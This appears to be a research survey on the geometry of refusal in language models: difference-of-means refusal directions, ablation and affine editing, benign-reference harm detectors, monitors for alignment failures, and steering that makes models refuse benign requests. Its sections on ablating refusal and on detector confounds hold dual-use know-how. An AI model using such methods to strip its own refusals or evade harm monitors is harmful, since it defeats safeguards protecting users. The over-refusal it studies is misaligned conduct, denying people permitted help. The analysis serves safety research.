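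Kadadekar mainly scored embeddings of finished responses and did not steer a model. The refusal direction is a difference of means, so it already has a second point. The argument does matter for steering when someone uses the benign mean as a steering vector, or when an intervention treats zero as if it were neutral.

### The component that activations share

A mean activation is a poor steering vector partly because most of it may be unrelated to the examples used to compute it. Activations tend to lie on one side of the origin, at some distance from it, so even unrelated texts have similar vectors. Researchers call this anisotropy.

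Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations. Across six representative models, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. It would be close to 0 if activations were spread evenly around zero.

A large shared component hides differences between vectors when their directions are measured from zero. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Centring them, which means subtracting their mean of (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1.

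In some models, the shared component makes up most of the vector. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the mean activation is more than 0.92 times as long as a typical activation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a milder case in the deeper layers of Gemma-2, where the average vectors for different tokens are about 0.6 to 0.7 times as far from their common centre as that centre is from zero.

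Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) showed this effect on steering vectors in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and checked which tokens each average promoted most. The top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the model's average activation on general text, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph".

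Centring also improved steering. Jorgensen and colleagues built vectors meant to make GPT-J perform a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. At one of the model's middle layers, accuracy across six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without it. Centring did not improve accuracy at every layer.

Subtracting the mean of general text from a benign mean again uses an unlabelled reference. If most of the general text is also benign, the two means will be close together, and the difference between them may reflect topic or format more than safety.

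Centring doesn't remove every kind of anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. At the layers they examined, two principal components accounted for 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, compared with 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. Subtracting the mean removes the common offset from both models but leaves Qwen3-8B's activations spread almost entirely along two directions.

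Anisotropy is not necessarily a defect, either. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out that activations that form clusters cannot always be spread perfectly evenly, and that some earlier conclusions depended on fragile measures. Anisotropy also doesn't fully explain Kadadekar's results. The worst AUROC, 0.358, came with one of the lowest cosines between the safe and unsafe means in the audit, 0.837, while the best AUROC, 0.545, came with a cosine of 0.999.

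### Resetting to the benign mean instead of zero

Directional ablation makes sense if benign activations have a component near zero along the refusal direction, as Arditi et al. reported for most harmless prompts. But if activations are generally far from zero, there is no reason to expect that component to be near zero in every model.

In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring from a reference point instead. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is the component that benign activations normally have. Their method, affine concept editing, changes an activation h to

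h′ = h − (h·r)r + (μb·r)r + αd

where μb is the benign mean, d is the harmful mean minus the benign mean, and r is d scaled to length one. The first subtraction is ordinary ablation. The next term puts back the benign mean's component, and the last adds as much of the harmful-minus-benign difference as the researcher wants. Setting α to 0 gives the activation the benign mean's component along r, and setting it to 1 gives it the harmful mean's.

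In the earlier example, the benign mean was (2, 3), the harmful mean was (5, 7) and r was (0.6, 0.8), so the means have components of 3.6 and 8.6 along r. Ablating the activation (10, 5) gave (4, −3), whose component along r is zero, unlike that of either mean. Affine editing with α = 0 gives (6.16, −0.12), whose component is 3.6, the same as the benign mean's. With α = 1 it gives (9.16, 3.88), whose component is 8.6, the same as the harmful mean's.

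Plain addition preserves the differences between prompts, so a strength α that doesn't disrupt responses to harmless requests may still leave the model refusing harmful ones. Affine editing first removes the activation's existing component along the direction, so the same α should have the same effect on any prompt.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten models, editing one layer near the middle of each and using Llama 3 70B to judge whether the responses were refusals. In Llama 3 8B, affine editing brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts much closer together than addition did. The rates matched almost perfectly at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, slightly beyond the theoretical values of 0 and 1. So some of the information that leads to refusal probably lies outside this one direction, or the estimated direction is slightly wrong. A more thorough method of erasing the concept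 didn't improve the results in preliminary tests, and often made them worse.

Affine editing showed the clearest benefit in a model based on RWKV, a recurrent design rather than a transformer. Ordinary ablation made the model produce strings of digits and fragments of words, while affine editing produced coherent text. This is good evidence that zero can be a bad reference point, though it comes from one unusual model. When the benign component is already near zero, the two methods do almost the same thing, which is why ablation could work so well in the models Arditi and colleagues studied.

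Affine editing uses the benign mean as a location and takes its direction from the difference of means. It changes only the activation's coordinate along that direction, so the edited activation can still be far from the benign mean in every other direction, and far from any real benign activation.

### A benign-only detector that works

One result seems to contradict Kadadekar's argument. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) detected harmful prompts with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964, using a reference built only from benign prompts.

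The method takes a model's activations at the last token of 200 Alpaca prompts and finds their first principal component. It then measures the angle between this direction and each activation, and fits a bell curve to these benign angles. A new prompt scores high if its angle is unlikely under that curve, whether too large or too small.

Llorente-Saguer tested this on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 520 further Alpaca prompts, in six variants of two Qwen models with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. In the chat version of the larger model, benign prompts averaged an angle of 67° (standard deviation 15°) and harmful prompts averaged 103° (standard deviation under 2°). The order was reversed in the smaller model's chat version, where benign prompts averaged 101° and harmful ones 75°.

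Llorente-Saguer treats this reversal as an unexplained difference between the model families. It may simply reflect the sign of a principal component, which is arbitrary. Reversing that sign in the larger model would turn 67° and 103° into 113° and 77°, close to the pattern in the smaller one. In any case, the benign prompts alone did not determine which side the harmful ones would be on, which is Kadadekar's point. The detector works around this by measuring how unusual an angle is, regardless of which way it deviates.

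But in the same study, plain cosine similarity to the benign mean, the kind of score that failed in Kadadekar's audit, also reached an AUROC of about 0.91 to 0.95, a result that the use of a symmetric score can't explain.

The results probably differ because of the data. Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench differ in topic, wording and format as well as harmfulness. AdvBench prompts are also unusually alike. Llorente-Saguer considers their shared sentence template the simplest explanation for their narrow range of angles, and says the key open experiment is a test on more varied harmful prompts.

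The detector also perfectly separated the AdvBench prompts from 250 XSTest prompts that sound aggressive but are safe, which is evidence that it doesn't respond only to alarming words. It could still be responding to format, since the safe XSTest prompts are mostly questions and the AdvBench prompts are mostly commands. Choosing each model's best layer on the evaluation data will also have raised the scores a little, although every layer scored less than 0.08 below the best.

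The two studies are therefore compatible. A benign reference can detect prompts that differ from the benign sample, as harmful prompts do in some test sets. Neither study shows that a benign reference can detect harmfulness when harmful and benign prompts are otherwise alike.

### Density models of benign data

Kadadekar limits the argument to similarity to a single mean. A density model of benign data also describes how the examples are spread around that mean, and so how unusual a new one is. The simplest version fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and measures the Mahalanobis distance:

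D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the benign mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to a step in a direction where benign examples vary a lot than to an equal step in a direction where they hardly vary. The four benign activations from earlier have mean (2, 3), a variance of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and no correlation between the coordinates. The points (4, 3) and (2, 5) are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.41 and 2.83, so the second is twice as unusual by this measure.

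The choice of distance measure can have a large effect on real text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic text embeddings. Ordinary distance from the safe mean separated them with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance from the same mean reached 0.944.

They also found that most of the safe embeddings lay in a thin, hollow shell around their mean. This is normal in high-dimensional data, because small deviations in a thousand coordinates add up to a large distance. The safe mean is therefore an atypical point, and a text whose embedding fell very close to it would be unusual.

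Perhaps for this reason, a density model can also rank harmful prompts as more typical than safe ones. When Ganguly and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to safe embeddings, it usually did so on AdvBench, where its AUROC was only 0.27. Their own method measures how a text relates to its nearest neighbours under three encoders. It reached about 0.96 on AdvBench, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on XSTest, depending on the version. It did no better than chance on pairs of responses that sometimes differed by a single word. Those pairs are the closest equivalent to Kadadekar's matched responses, but many of the supposedly safe ones contained profanity, so they were a poor definition of safe text.

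Even a good density model measures how unusual something is, and harmless things can be very unusual. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added Mahalanobis distance to a safety classifier in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They tested it on seven kinds of failure that were missing from its training data, including deception and extreme sycophancy. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, adding the distance raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8%. But it also flagged 98.4% of safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none of them.

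Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the benign reference cut the false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering the detection rate. This is an easy fix once someone knows that Swahili is missing, but examining a benign sample doesn't show what it leaves out. Another option is to model malicious inputs as well. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language models that compares an input's distance from benign examples with its distance from malicious ones, and reports that it outperformed a benign-only design.

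## How benign activations are spread

A density model needs the spread of the benign activations as well as their mean. If benign activations varied most along the line that leads to harmful ones, a benign sample would at least show which line to search for harmful activations.

### The main axis of benign variation

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured the angle between a harm direction and the first principal component of benign activations in 12 small models. These were a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" chat model, whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction, from each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. The harm direction was the difference between the mean activations on 100 AdvBench prompts and on 100 Alpaca prompts. The angle averaged 81.7° and was between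 76° and 87° in every model.

The harm direction lies at 81.7° to the main benign axis. The cosine of that angle is 0.14, so only about 2% of the harm direction's squared length lies along the axis. But random vectors lay 88° from the harm direction on average, so the harm direction is, if anything, a little closer to the main benign axis than expected by chance.

The more practical test is how well a benign sample detects harm. Llorente-Saguer scored harmful prompts from three collections against benign ones from Alpaca and XSTest. These are averages over the 12 models:

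| Score | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 71% |
| Position along the main benign axis | 0.665 | 1% |
| Position along a random vector | 0.641 | 3% |
| Angle from the benign mean | 0.607 | under 1% |

The two benign-only scores stayed below 0.78 in every model. The main benign axis did barely better than a random vector, and the angle from the benign mean did worse. Even these scores are inflated, because Llorente-Saguer reversed any benign-only or random score below 0.5. The result is unsurprising given Kadadekar's proof that safe examples can't determine the direction of unsafe ones.

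How well the angle from the benign mean separates harmful prompts from benign ones also depends heavily on which benign prompts are used for testing. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, the angle separated AdvBench from XSTest with an AUROC of 0.970, but it separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of only 0.625.

In the earlier study of benign-only detection, Llorente-Saguer reported AUROCs of at least 0.937. Final punctuation may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. The later study found that every AdvBench prompt ended in punctuation, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts, so a rule based only on the last character separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. The later study strips final punctuation from every prompt. The earlier protocol doesn't mention this step, and it took activations at the last token, which for an AdvBench prompt may have been the full stop. That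 would help explain why the harmful prompts had such similar angles. However, the later study also combined activations from the whole prompt, changed the scores and added test sets, so punctuation may not explain the whole drop.

### What remains without the harm direction

To find out how much information about harm lies outside the difference of means, Llorente-Saguer removed that direction from the activations of the four chat models and trained a new linear score on what was left. The average AUROC fell to 0.598, and the two Qwen models were close to chance. When the activations came from the last token of the chat template, the average fell only to 0.780. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction rather than spread over many.

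This test is less informative than it looks, because removing the difference of means always gives both groups the same mean. In the earlier example, the benign mean was (2, 3) and the harmful mean was (5, 7). Without their components along (0.6, 0.8), both become (−0.16, 0.12). Any linear score then has the same average for both training groups, so it can separate benign from harmful prompts only through differences in shape, such as a longer tail on one side, or differences between the training prompts and the test prompts.

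A signal spread evenly over a hundred coordinates would score just as badly, since its difference of means is also a single vector. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that harm has only one dimension. The 0.780 is more interesting because it suggests that usable differences remain at the last token even when the means are equal.

Benign and harmful activations vary most along different directions, with their first principal components 65° apart on average. A steering vector can therefore move the benign mean to the harmful mean without making benign activations vary the way harmful ones do.

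### Two readings of the same layer

Most of Llorente-Saguer's results use max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens. If a three-token prompt has the activations (1, 5), (4, 2) and (3, 3), the pooled vector is (4, 5), which is not the activation at any of the tokens. Arditi and colleagues instead took activations at single tokens after the request.

In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared a harm direction from pooled activations with a difference-of-means direction from last-token activations, using the same chat template and layer. The two directions were about 73° apart, but each separated harmful from benign prompts with an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of activation it came from. The pooled direction scored 0.98 on last-token activations, and the last-token direction scored 0.94 on pooled activations.

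Two directions 73° apart can both separate the groups because separation depends on the gap between the groups relative to the spread within each. A step along one direction moves an activation 29% as far along the second, which can be enough to separate the groups if each has little spread along the second.

Removing the last-token direction from pooled activations changed the AUROC of a newly trained score by at most 0.02. Removing it from last-token activations lowered the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40. A researcher who examined only last-token activations could therefore conclude that the harm signal had mostly disappeared, even though pooled activations still contained nearly all of it.

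A claim about "the" harm direction is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the tokens, any pooling and the prompts. Detection also can't show which direction the model uses, as Llorente-Saguer points out. Earlier intervention tests support directions taken at the tokens after the request, but those results may not hold for a pooled direction that detects harm equally well.

The direction can also change with training. In three of the families, the pooled direction turned by 17° to 39° between the base model and the chat model, and the base model's direction still worked well. In Gemma-3 it turned by 73°. The base direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

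A difference of means can miss information that the activations contain. In layers 2 to 20 of the Qwen2.5 models, its AUROC fell below 0.80. A score based on angles, trained on both harmful and benign examples, stayed above 0.95 in the same layers.

### Clusters of tasks

A principal axis describes benign requests as one cloud. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked for groups within that cloud. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts from five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decrypting a cipher and answering a question from a supplied passage. Some prompts applied a harmless task to text that sounds dangerous. For example, a request to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" is benign, but a model may refuse it.

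The silhouette score measures how well activations cluster by comparing each activation's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better-separated clusters. Grouping the activations by task gave the highest score, 0.45, at layer 12. Grouping them within each task by whether the model refused gave at most 0.17, at a later layer.

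At layer 12, the benign prompts that the model refused were inside the clusters of benign prompts that it answered. For example, a benign translation request that the model refused lay among other translation requests, away from the harmful requests that it refused.

A single mean can't represent benign activations that form a separate group for each task. Suppose answered translation requests have a mean of (0, 0), answered sentiment requests have a mean of (10, 0), and over-refusal adds 2 to the second coordinate in both tasks. With equal numbers of answered requests from each task, the benign mean is (5, 0), which is far from both groups. If the model over-refuses 30 translation requests and 10 sentiment requests, the mean of those 40 requests is (2.5, 2). The difference from the benign mean is (−2.5, 2), which points mostly from sentiment towards translation, even though over-refusal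 changes only the second coordinate.

Maskey and colleagues found a similar distortion in real activations. Refused and answered benign prompts looked much farther apart when they pooled tasks than within a single task. Pooling was especially risky in the original sample because all 48 over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis, while the answered prompts came from every task.

The clusters may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. Each task had a fixed instruction, and a linear classifier could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Wording each task in many different ways would be a better test of whether the model groups prompts by what they ask for.

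A larger experiment used twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, including 233 over-refusals, and added Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Llama's over-refusal rate was 36.7% for translation and 24.0% for finding keywords, but 0.5% for shuffling words. Clusters of tasks appeared in all three models, with peak silhouette scores between 0.445 and 0.551.

The evidence that over-refusal has a different direction in each task is weaker outside Llama. Maskey and colleagues calculated how much of each set of refusal directions its single best direction could capture:

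| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The gap is large in Llama but only about 4 to 6 points in the other two models. In Gemma, the overall over-refusal direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, so one direction may describe both kinds of refusal fairly well.

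### From layer to layer

These measurements describe particular layers, but in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) followed prompts through every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed a new harm direction from the difference of means, adjusted for the spread within each group much as Mahalanobis distance is. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the last token's activation.

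The cosine for benign prompts did not drift steadily across layers. In a random sample of 500 prompts, the benign average stayed within one standard deviation of zero, while the harmful average rose from layer 8 to layer 32. For benign prompts, the cosine increased in 49% of the steps between layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 48% in OLMo2-7B, close to the 50% expected by chance. For direct harmful requests, it increased in 79% and 82% of steps. Prompts that Mohammad and Bayazıt classed as social stereotypes were much closer to the benign pattern, at 58% and 55%.

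The direction changes at every layer, and the method chooses each one to separate harmful from benign prompts at that layer. A rising cosine may therefore mean only that the two groups are easier to separate at later layers, not that harmful prompts move along a single line while benign prompts stay put. Mohammad and Bayazıt also accept a reviewer's point that their theoretical proposition nearly restates the observation, since it assumes that the harmful projection grows while the benign one stays bounded.

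The path through the layers adds fairly little to detection. On OLMo2, the final layer's cosine alone reached an average F1 score of 87.8, and features of the whole path reached 89.3. (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) The benefit was slightly larger on jailbreaks, but the jailbreak test shared a source with the training data. On the 412 jailbreaks least like that data, the full method's F1 fell from 98.4 to 95.7.

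A flat average also hides differences among benign prompts. Across the four models, the detector wrongly flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of Alpaca prompts, but no prompts from a coding benchmark or a set of school mathematics problems. A sample consisting mainly of code and mathematics would therefore understate how often the detector flags benign prompts.

### Wording, format and source

Collections of harmful and benign prompts differ in much more than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on model activations and got over 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same collections. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using the language model, usually exceeded 95%.

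They then asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while preserving their grammar and length, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The activation classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their format, the classifiers correctly accepted between 83% and 100% of them. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so both format and alarming words caused errors.

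After training on benign prompts from Alpaca and a collection of forbidden questions, the classifiers caught only 0.4% to 15.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a source they had not seen. Alpaca and AdvBench both consist largely of instructions, so the classifiers may have learned to label questions as harmful and instructions as safe.

An untrained network is a useful control because it can't have learned what harm is. In a forum report, Maruyama and Pace examined 39 saved checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from near its random starting point to the finished chat model. For each checkpoint, they computed the difference of means between harmful prompts from BeaverTails and benign prompts from Alpaca. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so it can separate two collections that use different vocabulary.

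Rewriting the test prompts with new words lowered the AUROC to about 0.6–0.8 at early checkpoints for some categories of harm. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so the rewriting had not removed every shortcut. A stricter test used prompts from Wang and colleagues that kept the harmful format but had harmless content. In an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace, the AUROC on these prompts was about 0.5–0.7 at initialisation and rose during training. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts brought back high scores at early checkpoints, because the groups could again be told apart by format.

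The rise on matched prompts is good evidence that the trained model represents something beyond format. The rise may still come mostly from vocabulary, since a trained model represents "bomb" as more dangerous than "bread".

Maruyama and Pace found that training also reduced the variance of both benign and harmful activations around their means by several orders of magnitude. This can improve separation between the two groups even if the direction between their means doesn't become more meaningful. When they assigned the labels at random, the average AUROC over 20 runs was about 0.51, close to chance. But individual runs varied more at later checkpoints, so a single high score is weak evidence.

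Although separation was high near initialisation, directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the finished chat model incoherent or failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onward had more predictable effects, and those taken after chat training had much stronger effects.

Llorente-Saguer's later study addresses several of these confounds. It strips punctuation to remove the full-stop shortcut. It uses HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which played no part in fitting the direction, to test whether the direction depends on quirks of AdvBench, and XSTest to test whether alarming words alone cause false alarms. A direction optimised on AdvBench and Alpaca scored between 0.961 and 0.979 on the four pairings of HarmBench or JailbreakBench with Alpaca or XSTest, averaged over the 12 models.

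These results look much better than those of Wang and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. An AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't change if all the scores in a new dataset shift by the same amount, whereas a classifier with a fixed threshold can fail completely after such a shift. Llorente-Saguer also trained on harmful instructions and tested on collections of mostly instructions, which is an easier transfer than from questions to instructions.

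A score can separate harmful prompts from both hard benign prompts and benign prompts from new sources without measuring harm. Suppose it gives one point for alarming words and one point for phrasing a request as a command. A typical AdvBench prompt gets two points, while an Alpaca command and an XSTest question about killing a Python process each get one. Ruling out such a score requires benign commands that contain alarming words and match harmful ones as closely as possible. These matched prompts are the strongest control, and testing matched prompts from new sources would show whether the result extends beyond one collection.

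### What a benign mean keeps and discards

Computing a difference of means requires only the average location of the benign activations. That difference often ranks harmful prompts above benign ones because the gap between the two groups is large compared with their spread along it. Over-refusal is a harder case because the mean blends different tasks together, and in Llama at layer 12, refused and answered benign prompts from the same task were only about half as far apart as different tasks were from each other.

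The benign mean also depends on the mix of prompts the researcher collects. In the example with translation at (0, 0) and sentiment analysis at (10, 0), raising the share of translation prompts from 50% to 90% moves the mean from (5, 0) to (1, 0), although each prompt's activation stays the same. Two researchers could therefore compute different refusal directions from the same model and the same harmful prompts. Neither could tell from the benign mean alone how widely the requests vary, which tasks they belong to or where the over-refused ones lie.

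## Steering towards refusal: harmful and benign requests are refused together

A developer who steers a chat model towards refusal usually wants it to refuse harmful requests more often while still answering benign ones. Arditi and colleagues didn't show whether this is possible, because they added the refusal direction only to harmless prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues measured refusal of both harmful and benign prompts, using 11 directions instead of one.

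### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. For example, a user may refer to a missing file or ask the model about its childhood. Joad and colleagues used four public datasets covering 11 categories of requests. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that a model can't properly fulfil: incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, unsupported tasks such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person.

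For each category, Joad and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on 32 benign prompts from the mean on 32 prompts that the model should decline. They call one of the resulting vectors the over-refusal direction, but this name is misleading. The vector is the mean activation on XSTest's unsafe prompts minus the mean on its safe ones, so it is another harmful-minus-benign direction.

They call cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions typical. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarities ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and XSTest) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes). Sampling error can't explain such differences, because separate samples from the same category gave directions with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

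A cosine of 0.5 is far higher than random vectors would give, but it may be weak evidence about refusal. Ten of the 11 categories take their benign prompts from the same collection, WildGuardMix, and sharing a benign mean can produce such a cosine by itself. Suppose two unrelated categories have the means (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the benign mean is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the benign mean from each gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5.

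### A test set that starts at 50%

Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts in four groups of 50: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, benign prompts that it refused and benign prompts that it answered. By design, the unsteered model refuses half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones, so its accuracy is 50%. These rates don't describe the model's normal behaviour, but they leave room for both kinds of refusal to rise or fall. A model that refuses everything also has an accuracy of 50%, so the two refusal rates are more informative than accuracy.

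The table shows what happened when they steered Gemma. Each range covers all 11 directions.

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (by design) | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

At the highest steering strength, every direction makes Gemma refuse nearly all requests. Joad and colleagues therefore compare steering to a single control knob that turns up refusal for both harmful and benign requests.

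The directions look less alike at a strength of 60, where the seven safety and policy directions make Gemma refuse at least 96% of benign prompts and the other four make it refuse 47–71%. But they seem to differ mainly in how much strength they need. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of benign ones. The humanizing direction gave almost the same result, 100% and 66%, at a strength of 60. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.41, so if both work through the component they share, the humanizing direction should need roughly twice the strength, as it did.

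This is decent evidence for the single knob, but Gemma refused at least 89% of harmful prompts at every strength tested, so the experiment left little room to show that any direction was more selective than the others.

### Weak steering

At the weakest setting, a strength of 10, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 50% to at least 89%, but over-refusal fell from 50% to between 20% and 29%. Joad and colleagues' statement that both rates rise with strength is therefore true only from 10 upwards. Taken at face value, these results mean that weak steering reduced both kinds of error.

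Another possible explanation is that Gemma's over-refusal rate was already below 50% before steering. The test set includes 50 benign prompts because the model refused them once, and it might not refuse all of them again. When Joad and colleagues ran Llama again without steering, it refused only 26% of the benign prompts instead of the expected 50%. If Gemma's unsteered rate were also about 25%, then weak steering would have left it roughly unchanged. But when they steered Gemma weakly by another method on the same test set, it refused 44–52% of benign prompts, which suggests that its unsteered rate was near 50%. A fresh run of Gemma without steering would show which rate is right.

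In Llama, gentle steering was somewhat selective, raising refusal of harmful prompts more than over-refusal for nine of the 11 directions. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, refusal of harmful prompts went from 44% to between 46% and 60%, depending on the direction, and over-refusal went from 26% to between 30% and 34%. These figures may be unreliable because they don't match the accuracies reported with them. Refusal rates of 44% and 26% imply an accuracy of 59%, but the reported accuracy is 71%.

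### Different reasons for refusing

The choice of direction has a clearer effect on the reason a model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand and asked for more context. When steered along the direction for unsupported tasks, it said it couldn't steal anything because it had no body.

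To measure this, they steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused and had a language model classify the replies. In Gemma, the humanizing and unsupported directions produced refusals based on the model's limitations every time. The effect was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason for refusal under the humanizing direction (48%). In Qwen-7B, steering along the refusal direction for incomplete requests reduced refusal, and the model answered 60% of the harmful prompts.

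The reasons for refusal might reflect the topics of the prompts used to compute each direction. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting the prompts to keep their topics but invite a different kind of refusal, then computing new directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals based on its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites changed the count by 4 to 7, and the remaining two did not change it as intended. Topic therefore doesn't fully explain the reasons, but most of the evidence for this comes from one of the six rewrites.

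### Ablating a single kind of refusal

If all refusals depended on one direction, ablating any good estimate of it should stop most of them. Joad and colleagues pooled prompts from all 11 categories and measured how many refusals each ablation reversed:

| Source of the ablated direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts (WildGuardMix) | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
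| Help with crimes | 14.1% | 39.1% | 48.3% |
| XSTest, unsafe against safe | 1.3% | 39.8% | 91.8% |
| Equal mix of categories, average of five samples | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Filtered mix of categories, best of five samples | 81.1% | 69.5% | 63.4% |
| Curated prompts from WildGuardMix | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |

Most directions from a single category transferred poorly, especially in Gemma, where none reversed more than 14.1% of refusals. The XSTest direction in Qwen transferred much better.

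The best mixed or curated direction for each model reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals. Joad and colleagues' main summary attributes these results to an equal, "round-robin" mix of categories, but in the detailed results, the Gemma and Llama figures match the best sample of a filtered mix, and the Qwen figure matches a curated set from WildGuardMix alone. Equal mixes reversed only 27% to 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. Diversity of sources therefore can't be the main reason some directions work so much better.

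The results for the two WildGuardMix directions are the hardest to explain. Both directions use 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts from the same dataset, yet in Gemma one reversed 1.8% of refusals and the other 75.8%. Directions from different samples of WildGuardMix had an average cosine of 0.98, and ablating a vector that close to the right direction would remove 96% of the component along the right direction. The samples were filtered differently, one by the model's own responses and the other by refusal labels supplied with the dataset. It is unclear whether this explains such a large gap, so the first direction's poor result is weak evidence that refusal needs several directions.

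The test prompts in the Llama column were ones that a small Qwen model refused, so Llama may have answered some of them without any intervention. That would explain why every ablation, however ineffective elsewhere, appeared to reverse at least 24% of Llama's refusals in the four non-safety categories.

Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a "safety-derived" direction suppresses safety refusals, which seems to contradict the 1.8% in Gemma. After the ablation, Gemma still refused at most 15% of the prompts in any safety category, but 34–45% of those in the four other categories. Joad and colleagues don't specify which direction they used, but the most likely explanation is that it wasn't the general safety direction in the table. The curated direction shows a similar pattern, reversing 95.7% of Gemma's safety and policy refusals but only 25% of the others.

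They add that this ablation brought over-refusal close to zero. Gemma's was already zero, because the benign test set included only prompts it had answered.

### A shared core of refusal features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions have such similar effects. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 features in each layer. For each category, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. In the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features were on all eleven lists. Eleven random lists of that length would have almost no features in common.

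They conclude that refusal has a shared core, plus a longer tail of features for particular styles and subjects. Some tail features respond to requests for drawings, for example, and others to anonymous threats. On this account, steering along any of the directions activates the core and makes the model refuse, while the tail affects the reason it gives. To test whether the features influence refusal, they built a steering vector for each category from its top 10 features. At the highest strength, these vectors made Gemma refuse 71–100% of harmful prompts and 65–100% of benign ones.

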